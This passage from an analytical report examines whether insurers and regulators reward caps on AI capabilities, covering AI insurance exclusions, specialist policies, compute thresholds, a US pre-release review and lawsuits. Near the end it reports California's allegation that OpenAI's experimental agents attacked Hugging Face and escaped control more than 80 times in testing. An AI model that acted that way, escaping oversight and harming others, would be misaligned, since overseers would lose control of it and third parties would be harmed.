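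| Claims in a bad year | $17 million | $500 million |
| Cost of the reserve, per firm | $700 | $49,000 |
| Premium per firm | $13,700 | $62,000 |

The shared defect makes the cover more than four times as expensive, and few firms would pay $62,000 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000. Real AI use is closer to the second column than insurers would like. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

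Limiting what each agent can do is worth more to the insurer when losses are linked. If every firm stopped its agent from paying out more than $50,000, the premium would fall by about $9,600 in the first column and about $53,000 in the second. But the limit has to work independently of the model. A firm's own payment software would still block a large transfer if the model failed, whereas a safeguard that the model's maker runs for every firm could fail for all of them at once.

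### The exclusions

Many insurers have prepared to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that American insurers can adopt. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses for harms such as injury, property damage and defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

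| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data with the "ability to create content or responses". That definition covers Fable 5.2, the less restricted Mythos 5.2 and the cheapest Haiku, so a firm that accepts a capped model loses the same cover as one that doesn't. An exclusion could create demand for capped AI if it made an exception for some restricted systems, such as agents that can't send payments, but Verisk's description mentions no such exception.

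The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A policyholder might lose cover even if a person approved the AI's work. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, warns that a broad exclusion could let an insurer reject a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause.

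More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions. CSIS names Berkley, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, Great American and Fairfax Financial. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

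Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it. AIG said it had no current plans to use its own, and in July a Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. An insurance lawyer told Insurance Journal that some insurers might not use the exclusions because customers would prefer a rival's policy, or might cover AI for an extra premium. Fewer customers have probably lost cover than the filings suggest.

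Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers didn't price the AI risk when they sold those policies, so they had no AI premium to reduce for customers who accepted a cap on the AI's capabilities.

### What specialist policies offer

A small market for stand-alone AI policies has formed to fill the gap. PYMNTS reports that their coverage limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and that they cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

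| Seller | What it covers | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re | An AI that performs worse than an agreed standard | Measured accuracy or error rates |
| Armilla | Errors, invented facts and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million | Its own evaluations of AI systems |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses caused by AI agents, up to $50 million | Certification under its own standard, AIUC-1 |
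| Testudo | Legal claims over generative AI | Data on past AI lawsuits |

AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy that covers poisoned training data and some legal claims. It is available only to companies that develop or run their own generative AI models, so firms that only use a service like ChatGPT can't buy it.

These policies are too small for premium discounts to cover the cost of a cap against catastrophe. In the earlier example of a maker facing a possible $1 billion disaster, a narrow cap cost $4 million a year and cut the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%. That cap would save an insurer that pays at most $50 million only $750,000 a year in expected claims. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the maker would recover less than a fifth of the cap's cost.

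With $300 million of cover, the insurer would save $4.5 million, just enough to pay for the cap. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly had up to that much cover for new AI risks in October 2025. But Kalinich says the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that build the leading models. Trout and colleagues also expect insurers to keep struggling with criminal misuse, which Fable's biology and cybersecurity caps are meant to prevent.

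AI makers also avoid many losses by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to that customer's fees from the previous 12 months. Much of the remaining loss falls on the customer and its insurer. The insurer can ask the customer to restrict its AI agent, but has little say over what OpenAI builds.

### Does any insurer charge less for a limit?

| Limit or check | Published discount | Best evidence that insurers care about it |
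| --- | --- | --- |
| Less capable model | None known | None |
| Narrower permissions | None known | Proposals to base the price on an agent's authority |
| Human approval | None known | Questions about oversight, and a broker's prediction about prices |
| AIUC-1 audit | None known | AIUC requires it before it will insure an agent |

The evidence is strongest for the audit. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was able to get insurance because of its AIUC-1 certification, which involves more than 5,000 adversarial tests. That makes the audit a condition of cover. A company might pay for the audit because the certificate can reassure customers, but ElevenLabs didn't announce a lower premium.

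Beazley, another insurer, also makes cover conditional on answers to structured questions about how a company governs its AI. Cowbell, which sells cyber insurance, may have come closest to pricing restrictions on AI. In July 2026 it added AI factors to its system for rating customers' risk, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. There is no public figure for how much a customer could save by restricting its AI.

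*AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports that the broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing. This suggests that a company might eventually pay more for insurance if it removes human approval, but a broker's prediction doesn't show that any insurer charges this way.

Researchers have proposed more systematic pricing. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) suggests that insurers assess agents by their autonomy and authority while data on past losses is scarce. Trout and colleagues would start from an agent's test scores, adjust for its design, safeguards and industry, and add a charge for linked losses. Under either approach, a firm could lower its premium by narrowing its agent's permissions.

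Many insurers don't currently assess the AI when they set prices. A technology company can buy an ordinary professional policy with an AI clause added, priced on its revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. Two similar firms would pay the same premium even if one firm's agent could spend up to $50 and the other's up to $50,000. P, the premium cut in the buyer's calculation, is therefore zero for the more cautious firm.

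Underwriters may still give discounts privately. Insurers that sell standard policies in the United States generally file their rates with state regulators, so a standard discount should leave a public record. Specialist policies from Lloyd's of London, the market behind several of the AI insurance products, are generally exempt from rate filing.

### A weaker model can be a worse risk

An insurer that covers an AI's mistakes has a reason to prefer the model that makes fewer of them, which is often the more capable one. If a weak model makes a costly error in 3 of every 10,000 jobs and a strong one in 1, the weak model's expected loss is three times as high for the same work. Munich Re's policy pays out when an AI falls short of an agreed standard, so a less reliable model would cost more to insure against the same standard.

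More capable models can still cause larger losses because companies trust them with more important work. Trout and colleagues find that reliability has improved more slowly than ability, and that the worst incidents have grown from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. A firm could use the strongest model but limit how much money it can move, which would keep errors rare and losses small. Insurers have more reason to reward that combination than a model that is worse at everything.

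AIUC-1 doesn't require a weak model. It tests whether an agent behaves safely under attack, so a very capable agent with good safeguards could pass. AIUC also has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Its founders argue that AIUC would suffer if certified agents caused losses. That gives it a real incentive to certify carefully, but Beazley backs the policies, so another company would bear at least part of any loss.

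Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's early investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. That gives him a financial interest in a company that judges products built on models like Anthropic's.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurers also began by taking customers' word for their precautions. Application forms asked whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Joerg Proeve, a former cyber insurance executive, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that applicants said yes, but half the time hadn't set it up properly. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surged in 2020 and 2021 and pushed insurers to check for themselves.

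It's hard to tell how much these checks reduced losses. Claims on stand-alone American cyber policies fell from roughly 70% of premiums in 2020 to about 45% in 2022, but insurers had also raised their prices steeply. If an insurer doubles its premiums and pays the same claims, that percentage halves even if no attacks were prevented. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, may have helped finance more attacks.

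The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Trout and colleagues describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American insurers' records of malpractice claims against anaesthetists and used them to develop safer practices. Deaths and premiums fell sharply. Other medical improvements may have contributed, but the project showed doctors specifically what was going wrong, which a questionnaire can't do.

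Multi-factor authentication is also a poor precedent for a capability cap. It takes a few seconds, leaves a computer as useful as before, and mainly protects the company that buys the insurance. An insurer that requires it asks for much less than one that tells a drug company to use an AI that can't do biology.

### Will AI insurance follow the same path?

Insurers began by excluding cyber losses from ordinary policies and then selling separate cover, and they are now doing the same with AI. Demand for this cover seems strong. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an industry think tank, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. These buyers weren't asking for weaker AI, but an insurer could make limits on the AI a condition of cover.

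AI also has some advantages for insurers. Before selling a policy, an insurer can attack a copy of the customer's agent thousands of times instead of waiting for real losses. Trout and colleagues suggest that model makers could tell insurers which safeguards a customer has switched on. This would be more reliable than a form filled in once a year. They think cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Their report came from AIUC, which would profit from a larger market.

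The first objection is that AI improves faster than insurance markets develop. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, while the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, agents can handle tasks eight times as long after a year, so last year's claims involve a much weaker product.

Insurers would also find an agent harder to inspect than a company's network. Security firms can scan a network from outside for known weaknesses, but a scan doesn't reveal how much money an agent is allowed to spend or who approves its decisions. Customers may refuse to hand over internal records in case the insurer uses them to dispute a claim. Insurers sometimes prefer not to look either, because they could be sued if they find a weakness and do nothing about it. Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that when something goes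 wrong, the records are often thin and the agent may not behave the same way twice.

Trusted access, which keeps a dangerous model from the public, can also make it harder for insurers to price the model's risk. CSIS cites an analysis by the insurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers could not judge what Anthropic's Mythos could do because its release was restricted.

As in cyber insurance, strict insurers could lose customers to rivals that check less. Testudo's policy already comes without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Big "I", an association of insurance agents.

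I expect insurers to start rewarding limits on what AI agents can spend, delete or send, because those limits reduce the claims they pay. They have much less reason to reward limits on an AI's biology capabilities, since an insurer covering an accounting firm, for example, doesn't expect a claim over an epidemic.

### The data an insurer would need

To price a cap, an insurer would need to know how often capped and uncapped agents cause losses when they do similar work. A count of incidents isn't enough, since a popular agent can have more accidents simply because more people use it. For each agent, the insurer would need:

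- the model version, the permissions and the safeguards that were on at the time;
- the number and value of the tasks it handled;
- the size and cause of each loss;
- near misses, such as a wrong payment that a person stopped;
- logs that show what the agent received, decided and did.

The logs matter because a loss might come from the model, the customer's instructions or a hacked web page, and a cap may prevent only one of these. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators could rerun the same prompts on the model without the customer's added software to see whether the model caused the loss.

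Insurers would need a lot of data to confirm that even a very effective spending limit reduces claims. Suppose 2% of firms without a limit make a claim each year, compared with 1% of firms with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an insurer would need a year of records from about 2,300 firms of each kind. If models changed so fast that only three months of records were still relevant, the insurer would need about 9,400 of each.

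Near misses would help because they are more common than claims. If 40% of unrestricted firms and 20% of restricted ones had at least one a year, about 80 firms of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. The insurer would still have to show that firms with fewer near misses also make fewer claims. As in the truck study, firms that choose limits may also be more careful in other ways. Comparing the same firms before and after they add a limit would partly account for this.

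No single insurer has enough customers to do this quickly, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records and governments to require reports of severe incidents. Insurers still couldn't use pooled claims to price a cap against biological weapons, because such attacks are too rare. They would have to rely on experts' estimates of how likely an attack is and on tests of how often people get past the cap.

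## Whether regulators reward a cap

Regulators can act before an accident happens, unlike insurers, which need a record of claims before they can price a cap. A regulator could give sellers a reason to adopt a cap by exempting weaker AI systems from some legal duties or approving restricted ones sooner, or it could order developers to limit what they sell.

### Which models escape the heaviest duties

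The European Union, California and New York all use training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, to help decide which developers have extra duties.

| Law | What it applies to | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, usually above 10^23 operations | Document the model, summarise its training data, follow a copyright policy | In force |
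| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Models above 10^25 operations | Also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | Models above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force |
| California, large developers | The same, if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and follow it | In force |
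| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tests as California | Broadly similar duties | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a developer to make its model less capable. A developer that stays just below 10^25 operations in Europe can avoid the duties in the second row, but the Commission can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, such as the model's size and training data. The 10^23 figure is looser still, because the Commission's guidelines allow for exceptions above and below it (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

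A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Another 2 trillion tokens would take it over. On Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The American threshold would cost ten times as much to reach.

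New York originally planned to define large developers by compute too. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a test that combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers replaced it with a revenue test. Anthropic's annual revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, so capping its models wouldn't exempt it from the extra duties.

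It isn't clear whether any developer has deliberately stayed below a threshold. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and a model just under the line might be all its maker could afford. Researchers could look for bunching just below the line, as economists do with tax thresholds, though a company's planning documents would be better evidence. If the distribution of models further from the line suggested about 15 just below 10^25 operations and 15 just above, but the actual counts were 30 and 5, avoidance would be a likely explanation.

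### Why compute is a poor measure of ability

Regulators like compute as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But Tech Policy Press argues that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine, because developers can plan a model to fit under a compute limit, improve their methods, or add abilities later through further training that uses little compute.

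Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, below both the European and American thresholds, and it would be just as dangerous. The AI Act's drafters expected this problem. A recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by Mishcon de Reya describes the threshold as an initial one that regulators should adjust over time and supplement with tests of ability.

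A model's compute count also doesn't show whether it has a domain cap. Two models of the same size have the same count even if one developer removed weapons biology from the training data and the other didn't. Exemptions based on compute therefore favour small models, many of which are just cheaper tiers, and give the maker of a large model no credit for restricting it.

The AI Act has one provision that might reward a cap. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can try to persuade the Commission that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The argument has to rest on the model's own characteristics, so it would probably work better for a model that never learned a dangerous subject than for one that relies on a separate classifier to block requests about it. The developer would still have to show that the model wasn't dangerous in other ways.

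### The American review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a way for the government to examine powerful models before their release. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), it was the administration's first direct involvement in such testing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* sets out how it should work:

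1. Officials develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

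Tech Policy Press reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days. Both versions called the framework voluntary and ruled out a compulsory licence. Just Security argues that the president would have needed a new law or an existing legal power to create such a licence lawfully, and the order didn't invoke any such power.

Because the tests measure ability, regulators could use them to reward some caps that don't count under compute thresholds. A developer might keep a model below the government's threshold by leaving out cybersecurity training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. A cap on biology would earn no credit on the same test. If officials test a model without its safeguards, a classifier that blocks every attack won't change the result. Since the tests are classified, a developer may also struggle to work out how much ability to remove.

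### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced that only a small group of customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20. OpenAI expected a broader release within weeks and objected to this kind of approval becoming "the long-term default".

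The government was concerned that criminals could use such models to find and exploit flaws in important computer networks. Officials had become more worried after Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview's abilities in April. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic of spreading alarm but accepted there was "some truth to it".

OpenAI said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools, so it released Sol in stages with stronger safeguards.

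Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the national security law publication *Lawfare*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so it had good reason to agree to a formally voluntary request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. It reports that officials finalised the details in early August but declined to publish them. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it.

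Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants at least know what they must do to get a licence. Fable 5's withdrawal didn't follow any formal testing or agreed threshold, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which calls the approach "the worst version" of licensing. The legal basis was also doubtful. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether the possibility of a foreigner getting controlled information from a model counts as an export.

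### Did stronger safeguards earn a faster release?

If the government rewarded caps, the most restricted models should have had the easiest time in June.

| Model | Restrictions | How the government treated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary safeguards | Left it on general sale |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unusually strict domain caps | Forced it off the market after three days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Fewer safeguards, but only for vetted organisations | Included it in the same order |
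| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stronger safeguards than OpenAI's earlier models | Approved about 20 customers at first |

GPT-5.5, the least restricted model open to the public, was the only one the government left alone. But it was also older and less capable, so this doesn't show that caps led the government to intervene. Officials seem to have reacted mainly to how powerful a new model was, and perhaps to which company made it. Fable 5 returned after Anthropic strengthened a classifier, which is better evidence that safeguards help. But the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 at the same time, and Anthropic had also made other commitments.

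Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research on Fable 5. According to ABC News, he agreed with Anthropic that other public models posed the same risks. He told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the government's action had a factual basis. If he was right about the other models, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect outsiders, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

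Faster approval could still be a powerful incentive, because new models earn so much. Suppose a model would bring in $10 million a day, and a cap would cut the review from 30 days to 10. If sales during a delay are lost for good, the cap would earn the developer an extra $200 million. If the cap also reduced sales by 3%, that would cost about $110 million over a year, so the developer would accept it. But if the developer saw a 50% chance that the cap would shorten the review, the expected gain would fall to $100 million and it would reject the cap.

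The maker would need a published rule, such as a 10-day review for any model that passes a particular test, but the American framework hasn't given developers one. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the framework will work, since companies can't tell what they would get in return for handing over their models.

### When a regulator can order a limit

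Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the AI Act, it can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. It could therefore tell a developer to cap a model, and could take the model off the European market if the developer refused.

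For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Losing access to Europe would probably be a bigger threat. If the company made a fifth of its sales there, it would lose €8 billion in revenue a year.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The questions show that the Commission is paying attention to models that companies have already restricted, though questioning a company is a much weaker step than issuing an order.

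An order to cap AI models works less well if customers can download an uncapped substitute. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the American government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The government might restrict companies that run models on their own servers while weaker but unrestricted models stay available to everyone.

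### Does a cap help a developer in court?

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

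The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so OpenAI's safeguards on its public products are a weak defence here. The state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but accuses the company of deliberately omitting or removing them during training and experiments. A developer that sells a capped model usually keeps an uncapped version for its own use and can still be liable for what that version does.

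Advertising a safeguard can also increase a company's legal risk. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring that it didn't provide. The state's frontier AI law adds a similar risk by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) describes an allegation that OpenAI broke this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denies. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to keep its caps but promise as little as possible about them, which would make it harder for buyers to compare products.

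Product liability may give developers a stronger reason to adopt caps. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and two of the suit's ten counts are product liability claims, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. In many American states, someone harmed by a product can win by showing that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. If a rival's uncapped model helped someone poison a town's water, the victims could cite Anthropic's Fable 5, a capped model already on sale, as evidence that a safer design was available.

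The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

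Several of its provisions affect the value of a cap:

- A manufacturer generally remains fully liable to the victim when a defect and a third party's actions together cause the harm. If a court found that a missing safeguard was a defect, the developer couldn't escape simply by blaming the criminal who used its model.
- The existence of a better product isn't enough on its own to prove a defect, so Fable 5 would be weaker evidence against a rival in Europe than in some American states.
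- Victims can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but businesses can't use the directive to recover their own losses.
- If a company breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts presume that its product was defective.

A cap helps under these rules only if it makes the product safer overall. Suppose a doctor asks about a drug overdose, a classifier mistakes the question for one about poisons, and the weaker fallback model gives the wrong dose. The patient's lawyer could argue the cap was the defect. The developer would have to answer for the attacks its cap missed and the mistakes the cap caused.

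### A new market, or one choice fewer?

A regulator can increase sales of capped AI in two very different ways. It can make the capped version more useful by permitting its use, so that some buyers prefer it even though the uncapped version is still available. Or it can take the uncapped version away. The invented figures below show what 100 hospitals might buy under different rules.

| Rule | Capped version | Uncapped version | Neither |
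| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special treatment | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Faster approval for the capped version | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Ban on the uncapped version | 85 | 0 | 15 |

Faster approval attracts 25 more hospitals that could have chosen the uncapped version, so it creates demand. The ban leads to far more sales, but the hospitals don't like the cap any more than before, and ten of them would rather have no AI at all. Sales alone are therefore a misleading measure of which policy creates the bigger market.

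The American government's actions in June 2026 fit the second explanation better because they limited what customers could buy without giving anyone a reason to prefer a capped model. The same is true of the export rules that kept Nvidia's best chips out of China.

Making caps mandatory can still protect third parties, which is also why truck limiters were made compulsory. It can also change what sellers compete over. If every developer had to block the same dangerous virology requests, a hospital would compare how often each model interfered with its ordinary work. A model that diverted 2% of harmless medical questions would have an advantage over one that diverted 15%. Developers would then have a commercial reason to make their caps more precise, even if all their customers would have preferred no cap.
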